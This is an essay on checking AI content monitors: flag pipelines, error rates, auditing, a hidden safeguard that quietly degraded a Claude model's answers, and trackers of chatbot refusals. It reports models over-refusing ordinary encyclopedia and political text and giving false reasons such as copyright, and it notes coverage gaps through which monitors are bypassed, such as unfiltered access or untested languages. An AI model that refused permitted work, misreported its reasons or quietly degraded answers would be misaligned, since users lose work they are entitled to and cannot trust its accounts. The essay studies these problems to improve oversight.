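# Overseeing the systems that monitor AI outputs: who should check them and what to measure

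## What AI content monitors do and how they go wrong

A content monitor is an automated system that checks whether the inputs or outputs of an AI service break a rule. Companies run monitors alongside their chatbots and other AI models because a model trained to decline harmful requests still sometimes answers them. When a monitor detects a possible violation in a message, conversation or account, it raises a flag. A flag can lead to a blocked reply, a closed account or, in some cases, a report to the police.

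OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have both published descriptions of their own monitors. These descriptions cover the design in more detail than the failures. A model can decline a request because of its training, or a separate monitor can stop the exchange. Anthropic tells developers that their software receives both events under the same label, "refusal", and that only a further field names the classifier that fired. Anyone who counts refusals without reading that field combines the mistakes of both systems.

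### How a message becomes a flag

A user might tell a chatbot that they are writing a thriller, then over several evenings gradually move from asking about the plot to asking about a real office building and the people who work there. The user may be a thorough novelist or may be planning an attack, and no single message is enough to tell which.

The simplest kind of monitor is hash-matching. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of an uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes this check for child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that catalogues such material. Hash-matching finds only catalogued images, so Anthropic also runs a classifier to detect images that are not yet in any database. Neither tool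 applies to the thriller writer, who has uploaded nothing.

A classifier sorts content into categories, and Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. People decide what it should look for. For its nuclear classifier, Anthropic used a list of risk indicators from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. The agency's staff had spent a year probing Claude models for weaknesses. The list was meant to distinguish discussion of weapons development from that of nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

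Many of today's classifiers are language models themselves. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of Claude models that the company has either prompted with written instructions or fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples. Several can run at once on the same conversation, each looking for one kind of harm. Together they must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey of online platforms, note that running a large model over every post is often too slow and too expensive.

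OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks whether content touches one of those fields and, if it does, sends it to a slower model called a "safety reasoner". The reasoner classifies the reply using a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. For some riskier uses, a further classifier watches the internal activations of the model writing the reply (the numbers it computes to produce each word) and pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. Running the reasoner only on flagged content saves time, but the reasoner cannot catch anything the fast classifier misses.

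Each of the thriller writer's messages might pass all of these checks. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message can look harmless alone while the pattern across a long conversation, or across several, looks worrying. For some kinds of misuse, Anthropic therefore summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for signs of trouble across an account. Monitors can also check text the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on its Fable models cover files, stored memory and web search results. A document that the chatbot fetched for a user could therefore trigger a block by itself.

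### What follows a flag

Some consequences follow automatically within seconds. Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer its reply away from harm, or stop the reply altogether. Fable models usually fall back to a weaker Opus model, which answers instead. The user sees a notice of the change, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning are blocked with no fallback. OpenAI used to move suspicious-looking accounts to a model with less cybersecurity skill, but by March 2026 it had replaced this with blocks on individual messages and thresholds for whole accounts.

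Slower consequences usually involve human review. At OpenAI, trained reviewers examine a flagged conversation in context, along with the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or escalate the case for closer review. OpenAI is less clear about how many flags people review. It writes without qualification that trained personnel assess what the monitors flag, but *Transparency & content moderation* says that the team "may review flagged content", and for biology and cybersecurity OpenAI reserves manual review for "certain cases". These descriptions may cover different products or kinds of harm, but either way, a person may not have reviewed a given flag.

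The person who handles a flag doesn't always work for the AI company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a service for businesses with strict confidentiality duties, in which flags go straight to the customer, whose own staff handle them.

If the company confirms a violation, it can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. OpenAI may extend a ban to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. For developers who use Claude through its API, Anthropic bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account, so a business may receive a warning for what its customers typed.

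The most serious step is referral, in which the company reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI investigates the more worrying cases further, using structured criteria, and notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The user need not have stated all of the target, means and timing, so the thriller writer, who has named a building but no date, could in principle be reported. Referrals also cover child abuse material. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports.

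### The four outcomes of a judgement

Whether the monitor was right about the thriller writer depends on what it decided and what was true, which together give four possible outcomes.

| | The content breaks the rule | The content does not break the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The monitor flags it** | Caught violation | False alarm |
| **The monitor lets it pass** | Miss | Correct pass |

Three rates come out of this table:

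- Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor flags: caught violations ÷ (caught violations + misses).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations: caught violations ÷ (caught violations + false alarms).

A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, puts numbers to these. As OpenAI reports, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. That is a recall of 82.9% and a false-positive rate of 4.7%. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol the recall was 66.2% and the false-positive rate 1%. The newer system caught more, and it also stopped nearly five times as many harmless requests. (The test counted the model's own refusals along with outright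 blocks, so it does not isolate the monitors.)

Precision carries over less reliably from a test to real use. At Astra's rates, 100 harmful and 100 benign requests would produce about 88 flags, 83 of them correct, for a precision close to 95%. If violations make up a smaller share of real traffic (a lower base rate), precision drops even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

Many classifiers produce a score, and the monitor flags anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also causes more false alarms. "Threshold" can also mean the standard of evidence a company requires before acting on a flag, such as OpenAI's "imminent and credible".

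Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The block included a safety margin of questions that were very likely harmless, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and a fallback was only frustrating. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should stop, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data built from the rules. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

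The 85% figure is based on the number of flags, which can fall because the classifier has learned to distinguish questions about lab results from questions about weapons, or because it has begun to miss real violations. Moving the threshold alone can only reduce false flags by missing more violations, or the reverse, so reducing both errors requires a better classifier. Anthropic verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. An overseer, meaning any person or body that checks a monitor from inside or outside the company, would want numerical results from that check at least as much as the 85% figure.

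### Monitoring and auditing

Monitoring runs continuously while people use the service. Auditing looks back over what has already happened. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give both ideas a precise form. They start from an assessment property, a function *f* that takes the history of a system's behaviour, written as a sequence of input-output pairs, and returns a value such as "satisfied", "violated" or "neither yet". A monitor is a program that computes *f*. A log auditor takes a record of pairs p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and computes the verdict at every point along it:

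*f′*(p₁, …, pₙ) = (*f*(p₁), *f*(p₁, p₂), …, *f*(p₁, …, pₙ))

Suppose the thriller writer and the chatbot have ten exchanges, and the monitor updates its verdict after each one. The auditor lists all ten verdicts in sequence, which shows when the verdict changed and therefore how long the company had to act.

Anyone with a monitor can therefore build a log auditor, as Alamdari and colleagues observe, by running the monitor on the first exchange, then on the first two, and so on. But an auditor built that way contains the same *f* and repeats every mistake the monitor made. It can reveal that the company ignored a flag, but not that the monitor failed to raise one when it should have. The paper's proof that its own method gives sound verdicts similarly assumes a labeller that recognises every relevant event in the text without error. To find a monitor's errors, the overseer has to score its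 judgements against a separate reference label, usually a person's decision.

The same paper gives a reason not to rely on a language model to read a whole log and list the violations. The researchers had AI agents plan truck deliveries, cook in a text game and carry out simulated science tasks under rules about the order of events. Language models that judged whole logs did worse at finding violations than a method in which a model only labels what happened at each step and a logic program tracks the rule. With this method, even small models matched or beat the largest ones judging alone. In controlled tests, the language models' accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew.

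Deliveries and recipes are very different from threats of violence, and rules about them have exact answers, which rules about harmful content often lack. But detecting a worrying pattern spread over several evenings also requires connecting distant events, which is difficult in both cases.

### Why the monitor itself needs checking

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms. A user whose harmless request is blocked may complain, and Anthropic asks for such complaints and uses them to narrow its classifiers. When a monitor misses harmful content, the user who wanted it does not complain. Human reviewers do not see the miss either, because only flagged cases enter their queue, and a private chat, unlike a public post, has no bystanders who might report it. The company may learn of the miss only when harm follows. Kath and colleagues also warn that safety systems can "silently become biased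 or outdated" as language and social norms change.

Even false alarms are discovered only if users notice them. The Fable fallback normally comes with a notice, but OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users when it acts against them, and Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* describes a safeguard that users could not see. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A user whose task only runs slowly has little reason to suspect a monitor. Some users also pay for false alarms, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, in the categories where it says its false-positive rates are lowest.

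The company that runs the monitor also has to deal with what it finds. Each extra flag can mean more work for reviewers, the loss of a paying customer or a hard decision about calling the police. Anthropic's dealings with its business customers show this pressure. Because misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5, arguing that effective detection requires it. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the policy hard to accept. Anthropic then designed the service that leaves stored data and flags with the customer, and promised eligible customers that it would retain none of their data on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the service was ready. The customers had legitimate reasons, including legal privilege, but by Anthropic's own argument the interim arrangement weakened detection.

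Companies sometimes put protection ahead of their commercial interests. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that the launch would annoy biologists. But in each case, the company that stood to gain or lose also decided how much protection was enough.

Anyone who oversees a monitor, or evaluates that oversight, must therefore be able to answer three questions. What should they measure, given that misses are hard to see and precision depends on how rare violations are? Who should check the monitor, given that the people with the fullest access work for the company? And who is responsible if the company reports a harmless novelist to the police, or mistakes someone's attack plan for fiction?

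## Writing down what a monitor may look for and do

Whether a flag on the thriller writer is a false alarm depends on what the monitor is supposed to catch. If the rule forbids planning violence but exempts fiction, a flag on a real novelist is an error. If the rule is to flag every detailed question about getting into a named building, the same flag is correct, and a novelist who objects is objecting to the policy. A company that has written down neither rule can decide afterwards whether the flag was an error.

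The number of errors a classifier makes depends on the rule it is scored against, as the biology block on Claude Fable 5 shows. The launch rule covered almost all biology, and Anthropic wrote a narrower one in August. Suppose a classifier blocks 90 out of 100 harmless health questions, such as questions about a lab result. Those blocks are false alarms under the August rule but correct under the launch rule, which arguably makes the other ten questions misses. Anthropic called the launch blocks "false positives" even though it had planned them, so it was scoring the classifier against a narrower rule than the one it was enforcing. A virologist who still got the weaker model after the August change had no error to report, because the new rule restricts virology on purpose.

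A published rule also lets outsiders recognise mistakes. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran Wikipedia articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a content monitor that software developers can call directly. OpenAI's description of the endpoint distinguishes extremely graphic violence from neutral depictions in context, which OpenAI does not count as undesired. The endpoint still flagged biographical text about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and anyone who reads the description can see that this was probably a mistake.

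### What the record should contain

For each monitor, the company should keep a record of:

- the rule, in the words that the monitor or its trainers actually use, and the reason for it
- who set the rule, who can change it, and whether a government or customer asked for it
- the threshold, both for raising a flag and for acting on one
- the traffic that the monitor covers and the traffic that it exempts
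- the action that follows a flag
- whether the company tells the user
- the date of every change, with the old wording kept next to the new.

The record should include the threshold, because a company can change it to make a monitor much stricter without rewording the rule. It should also include the rule's old wording, so that an auditor looking at a flag from March can see the rule that applied then. Some of this can reasonably stay confidential, since a published threshold helps people who want to stay just under it, but an overseer needs all of it.

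### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model as Fable 5 for the general public and, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of safety tests and disclosures, listed the new classifiers on Fable 5, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on frontier AI development. The last category included building pretraining pipelines (for a model's first and largest round of training), building distributed training infrastructure, and designing chips for machine learning.

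Users saw a notice when one of the other classifiers fired, but the safeguard on AI development was invisible to them. Anthropic has since replaced the paragraph that described it, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) copied the original. Fable 5 would keep answering flagged requests while Anthropic limited its effectiveness by changing the prompt, using "steering vectors" (adjustments to the numbers the model computes internally), or applying a light form of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

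Users who made these requests got Fable 5 itself, deliberately made worse at the task. The original paragraph stated that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Accounts of the case, including Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, often say instead that Anthropic silently sent the requests to a weaker model.

Researchers found the paragraph within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a research tool underhandedly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best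 model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that cancer and Alzheimer's researchers would get worse help with the AI part of their projects.

Most of these objections concern the restriction itself and would also apply to a visible one. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but consistent and within Anthropic's rights, and thought the hidden one caused the damage.

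Anthropic changed its approach the day after the launch, keeping the restriction but making it visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now leads to the same visible fallback as requests flagged by the other classifiers. The API blocks flagged requests and returns a reason, and developers can arrange for a fallback.

Anthropic also added reasons for the rule. The system card gave a safety reason, that Fable 5 might speed up developers who lacked comparable safeguards, and noted that the terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic then told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also wanted to protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. These reasons would justify different rules. A rule based on safeguards would exempt competitors with comparable safeguards,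 one based on competition would not, and one based on national security might exempt every American company.

The table fills in a sample record for this safeguard from what Anthropic made public.

| | At launch, 9 June 2026 | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Limit help with frontier language model development | Same |
| Reason | Avoid speeding up less careful developers; enforce the terms of service | Same, with national security added in a press statement |
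| Who set it | Anthropic; no person or team named | Same |
| Threshold | Not stated | Not stated |
| Traffic covered | Fable 5, with about 0.03% of traffic affected | Fable 5, with no new estimate |
| Traffic exempted | Mythos 5, for vetted partners | Same |
| Action | Fable 5 answers less effectively | Apps: an Opus model answers. API: a block, or a fallback if the developer has arranged one |
| Does the company tell the user? | No | Yes, every time |
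| Date of change | First version | Announced 10 June; system card revised 11 June |

Anthropic put a dated changelog at the front of the card that lists which sections it changed and why, which is better than editing them silently. But the changelog does not include the old paragraph, so a reader who wants the rule as it stood on 9 June has to find it on a third-party blog.

### Should an intervention ever be hidden?

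In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic explained why it had originally chosen a hidden safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. They can't probe a hidden one in this way, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly, ship it quickly and expect "very few false positives". When Anthropic announced the change to a visible safeguard, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

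Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that reasoning about probing but still rejects the policy because of its effect on users whom the safeguard does not touch. If the safeguard fires on 0.03% of queries but people behind 3% of queries suspect it, every odd answer about machine learning starts to look like sabotage. He would rather have a visible fallback that fires ten times as often, since the worst that can happen is an answer from Opus, which is a good model. Anthropic had tried to head off such worries by promising in the original card, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". But users could not check that promise or the 0.03% figure, and many on social media assumed that the true figure was higher.

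He also points out that every AI company already uses training to hold its models back in ways users cannot see. That is true, but training changes the model for everybody. The Fable 5 safeguard picked out particular requests, so two customers paying for the same model could get work of different quality without either knowing.

Hiding the intervention also deprives an overseer of the complaints that would help find false alarms. Someone who gets a slightly worse training script will probably blame the model or themselves, and may build on the script. The case for keeping the threshold secret is reasonably strong, because publishing it would mostly help people who mean to evade it. The case for hiding that the company has acted on a request is much weaker, at least when the user is left relying on a degraded answer. Mowshowitz names alternatives that involve no pretence: removing the offenders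 from Fable 5, banning their accounts, or admitting only approved users to the restricted work.

### What an outside tracker can detect

Anthropic at least disclosed its hidden safeguard. To find changes that a company never mentions, outsiders have to test its system repeatedly and compare the results. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to do this. They chose 421 topics, mostly from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, plus 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and used the same version of each page throughout, so that any change in the results had to come from the AI system. Every two weeks over the summer of 2025, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, testing DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. They also sent the pages directly to OpenAI's moderation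 endpoint every week. Software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an error code or a stock phrase such as "I can't repeat".

The systems refused or flagged few encyclopedia articles. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, the endpoint flagged 2.4%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On topics censored in China, DeepSeek's refusal rate rose to about 31%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

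The refusal rate fell from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5, which Dai and colleagues take as confirmation of OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less often than its predecessors. The drop is weaker support than it looks, because GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, against 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the rates are roughly 1.2% and 1.1%, if the shares hold for the same period. But the researchers doubt that length was the true reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer articles, so some of these refusals may have been moderation. AI Watchman's refusal rate also leaves out GPT-5's softer ways of avoiding a task, such as offering a summary or cutting out the graphic parts.

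The tracker also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the endpoint showed no such rise. GPT-5's refusal rate on the abortion pages rose from 0% to 20% in the week of 2 September, when Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills. GPT-4.1's rate on those pages reached 30% soon afterwards.

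Each topic contains at most ten or so pages, so the Israel jump amounts to about four articles and the first abortion jump to two. Because language models also vary from one run to the next, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 some of the abortion pages another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the task without explicitly refusing the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated comparison page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed in the regular rounds, so a single run can miss a refusal that happens three times out of four. A real change on abortion is still likely, because a page that GPT-4.1 refuses this consistently would probably not have passed by chance in round after round. The Israel figures are less certain because they come from one run per page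 in each round.

Even strong evidence of a change does not show its cause. OpenAI might have rewritten a rule, moved a threshold or updated the model for unrelated reasons, and Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about Texas. The models' explanations do not settle the question either. For example, they cited copyright when refusing to repeat Wikipedia text that anyone may legally reproduce. Because the test uses pages that ought to pass, it measures false alarms but not misses. It would also not detect a safeguard like the original one on Fable 5, which produces no refusal phrase.

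Cost is another limit. One round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. Testing all three weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300, and the repeats needed for reliable error margins could multiply that by a hundred. The company could answer the same question by adding one dated line to its own record.

### When governments influence the rules

Some government influence is public. Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", as Dai and colleagues note, and since July 2025 US government policy has been to contract only for language models that are "ideologically neutral". In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement against companies that secretly train models to slant factual answers. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) considers that concern speculative and contrasts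 it with evidence published that month of a different problem.

The evidence came from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, which Meta created and funds, reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms. In March 2026 its researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies, including Meta. Two requests asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticising a government or leader. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material that justified or depicted violence. The targets came from five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Using four targets in each place and repeating each request five times would have produced 14,000 responses, but the researchers received 13,524.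 An automated classifier sorted these into refusals and compliance, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one against the king of Thailand. Refusals to give an opinion did not differ significantly between the two groups of places. When the models did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places than in the permissive ones.

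The researchers sent all their requests in English from Australia, through servers mostly in the US, so Thai or Chinese law did not obviously apply. The Board says it cannot determine the cause of the refusals, and they do not mean that any government had asked for them. The pattern might come from training data or a deliberate restriction. It might also come from training models to keep users out of danger, since a protest flyer can lead to arrest in Thailand but rarely does in Chile. Models that advised against protesting often mentioned legal and physical risk.

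A published rule would help to tell these explanations apart, and the models' own accounts could not replace one. Some models' answers to the researchers described a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then criticised other named leaders on request, and the Board could not find any such policy.

The Board also sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK, as Asare-Kyei (2026) describes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*. The requests asked whether each agency had sought users' prompts or chatbots' replies, or had tried to get models to include or leave out particular information or opinions. No agency supplied the information the Board wanted. Asare-Kyei, a Board member, writes that Meta had no part in the research.

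Asare-Kyei describes all the requests as declined, but the answers imply different things. Every agency in Brazil and Germany, most of those in India, and two in the UK said they held no such information or had no relevant policy, which may be true. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of the information, citing national security and criminal investigations among other grounds. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and commercial confidence, and upheld its refusal on appeal. Britain's technology department said the search would cost too much and did not reply to a narrower request, and the South African department gave no formal answer. The requests show that the public cannot find out whether governments are applying hidden pressure, but not that any government is doing so. They also left out the US and China, where most of the leading models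 come from.

Companies could supply the missing information themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, and OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to restrict content. The Board wants companies to disclose how they respond to any government request that affects what a model says, and to tell users which country's restriction caused a refusal.

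A dispute in the US shows why the record should name whoever asked for a change. Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both to comply with US export controls, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the relaunch included a new classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often, and that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards. A developer whose debugging session the classifier flagged in July would want to know whether Anthropic chose the stricter setting or accepted it as a condition of relaunching the model.

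### Traffic that no monitor reads

The Board reached the models through Google and Microsoft cloud services, which offer their own content filters. The researchers switched these filters off to study the models alone. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the 34% figure does not describe how monitors treat political speech. It also shows that a customer can, at least in some cases, run the same model with or without a filter. A company that reports good results for its monitor may therefore be describing only some of the ways people reach its model.

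Such coverage gaps can be deliberate. Mythos 5 is one example, and Anthropic also has a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards. These exemptions are defensible because they spare legitimate researchers false alarms, but someone has to write down who qualifies and whether anything else monitors the exempted traffic.

Other gaps arise because nobody tested a particular language. When Dai and colleagues first asked DeepSeek about Taiwan, in February 2025, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered in Russian. Research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited by the EFF, an American digital rights group, found persistent inequities in how social media platforms moderate four languages with little training data. A monitor may technically cover such a language but recognise very little in it.

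Gaps in a monitor's coverage distort its measured recall. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations in the traffic it reads, but reads only 80% of all traffic. If violations are spread evenly, it catches 72% of the total. If people with bad intentions favor the unread traffic, it catches less than that. The company would report 90% recall in both cases.

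## Measuring misses and false alarms when violations are rare

Most conversations with a chatbot break no rule, which makes a monitor's mistakes hard to count. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 contain a violation (a base rate of 0.1%). Its recall is 84%, the figure that Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, measured for the best of 14 openly available monitoring models. Its false-positive rate is 1%. (Anthropic reported less for an earlier version of its own classifiers, which raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.)

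| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Flagged** | 840 | 9,990 | 10,830 |
| **Not flagged** | 160 | 989,010 | 989,170 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 840 of the 10,830 flags are correct, so precision is about 8%. A reviewer who opens flags at random will read about twelve harmless conversations for every violation. The monitor wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, but precision is low because harmless conversations outnumber violations 999 to 1. If each flag takes five minutes to read, reviewers need about 900 hours to read them all, and more than 830 of those hours go to harmless conversations.

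With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same monitor raises 999 false alarms instead of 9,990. Precision rises to about 46%, and reading time falls to about 150 hours. Better recall would help reviewers far less. Catching all 1,000 violations at the original 1% false-positive rate would raise precision only from 8% to 9%.

A flag on the thriller writer is therefore weak evidence by itself. Without other information, a conversation that this monitor flags is probably harmless.

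### Why "99% accurate" says almost nothing

Accuracy is the share of judgements that are correct. The monitor with the 1% false-positive rate judges 989,850 of the 1,000,000 conversations correctly, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A monitor that never flags anything scores 99.9%, because it is right about every harmless conversation. Even the version with a 0.1% false-positive rate scores slightly below 99.9%, although it is far more useful than no monitor.

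Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show the same effect on real text in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They ran a filter built from ten keywords on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

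A company that advertises its monitor as "99% accurate" might also mean that the monitor is right about 99% of harmless conversations, or that it catches 99% of violations. The monitor in the example meets the first description, yet 92% of its flags are wrong. An overseer should ask for the four counts in the table, which are enough to calculate every other rate.

Caught violations and false alarms are fairly easy to estimate, but the 160 misses are much harder to find. People label a random sample of 1,000 flags and find that about 78 are correct. Precision is therefore about 7.8%, give or take 1.7 percentage points, which means the monitor caught between about 660 and 1,020 violations. Because almost all traffic is harmless, the same sample also gives the false-positive rate, which is about 10,000 false alarms in 1,000,000 conversations, or about 1%.

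### Looking for misses in unflagged traffic

About one in every 6,200 of the 989,170 unflagged conversations is a miss. A random sample of 3,000 contains half a miss on average and has a 62% chance of containing none. If it contains none, a company could truthfully report that its reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found no violations.

That result still allows for many misses. If a share *p* of unflagged conversations are misses, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n* (the rule of three). Any larger share would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. For a clean sample of 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, or about 989 misses in the unflagged traffic. Recall could then be as low as 840 ÷ (840 + 989), or about 46%. So we can't tell from the clean sample whether the monitor catches 84% of violations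 or misses more than half.

How many labels would be enough? To estimate a share *p* to within a fraction *d* of its true value, with 95% confidence, reviewers need about

*n* = (1.96 ÷ *d*)² × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

labels. Wei and colleagues calculate that a share of 0.1% takes 95,941 labels to pin down to within a fifth. Misses in the example are about six times rarer, so the same precision would take some 590,000 labels, more than half the traffic. But an overseer can accept a rougher answer. About 95,000 labels would put the number of misses between 80 and 240, and recall between 78% and 91%. At five minutes each, that is still about four years of one person's work.

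Language models can do much of this reading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. A model labels sampled posts at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. But the model also raises false alarms. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a model that wrongly flags 0.1% of the remaining content produces about as many false alarms as correct detections.

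The problem is worse in unflagged traffic, because the monitor has already removed most of the violations. Among 95,000 unflagged conversations, such a labeller would mark about 95 harmless ones and at most 15 real misses. If all those labels were treated as correct, estimated recall would be 42% instead of 84%. People can correct this with little effort by reading the 110 or so conversations that the labeller marked. They also need to read some that it passed, since a labeller built on a similar model may miss the same things as the monitor.

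Contracts or privacy promises sometimes bar everyone at a company from reading the traffic. For this situation, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a separate model, on public data labelled by people, to predict whether a monitor's decision was right. It tests this checking model on one dataset at a time, each left out of training. The weakest of the three monitors was right 58% of the time, and the best version of the checking model correctly judged 84% of that monitor's decisions. On another monitor, the best version did an average of 11 points better than assuming every decision was right, but it helped on only six of the 13 datasets. When the checking model could see only a scrambled fingerprint of each text, the gain ranged from −0.5 to 3 points.

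Attacks are far more common in these datasets than in ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 6,200 is a miss, even a good checking model will mostly flag decisions that were correct. The model could help reviewers choose which conversations to read, where they are allowed to read them, but it is a poor basis for estimating recall.

Reports from outside offer another check, and they need no sample. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that every miss a company confirms after a user's report lowers the highest recall it can claim. With *T* violations caught and *C* distinct misses confirmed,

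recall ≤ *T* ÷ (*T* + *C*)

Suppose outsiders report 40 missed conversations in the example and the company agrees that each was a violation. Recall then cannot exceed 840 ÷ 880, or about 95%, no matter how many other misses went unreported. If the company had claimed 97%, those 40 cases would refute it. *T* has to include violations that the company caught by other means, or this upper limit will be too low. A lack of reports does not show that recall is high, particularly for private chats.

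### Sampling by the monitor's score

A plain random sample spends most of its labels on recipes and homework. Reviewers can do better by using the monitor's scores, because a conversation that scored just under the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored near zero. In stratified sampling, they sort the unflagged conversations into bands by score, label a random sample from each band, and weight each result by the size of its band:

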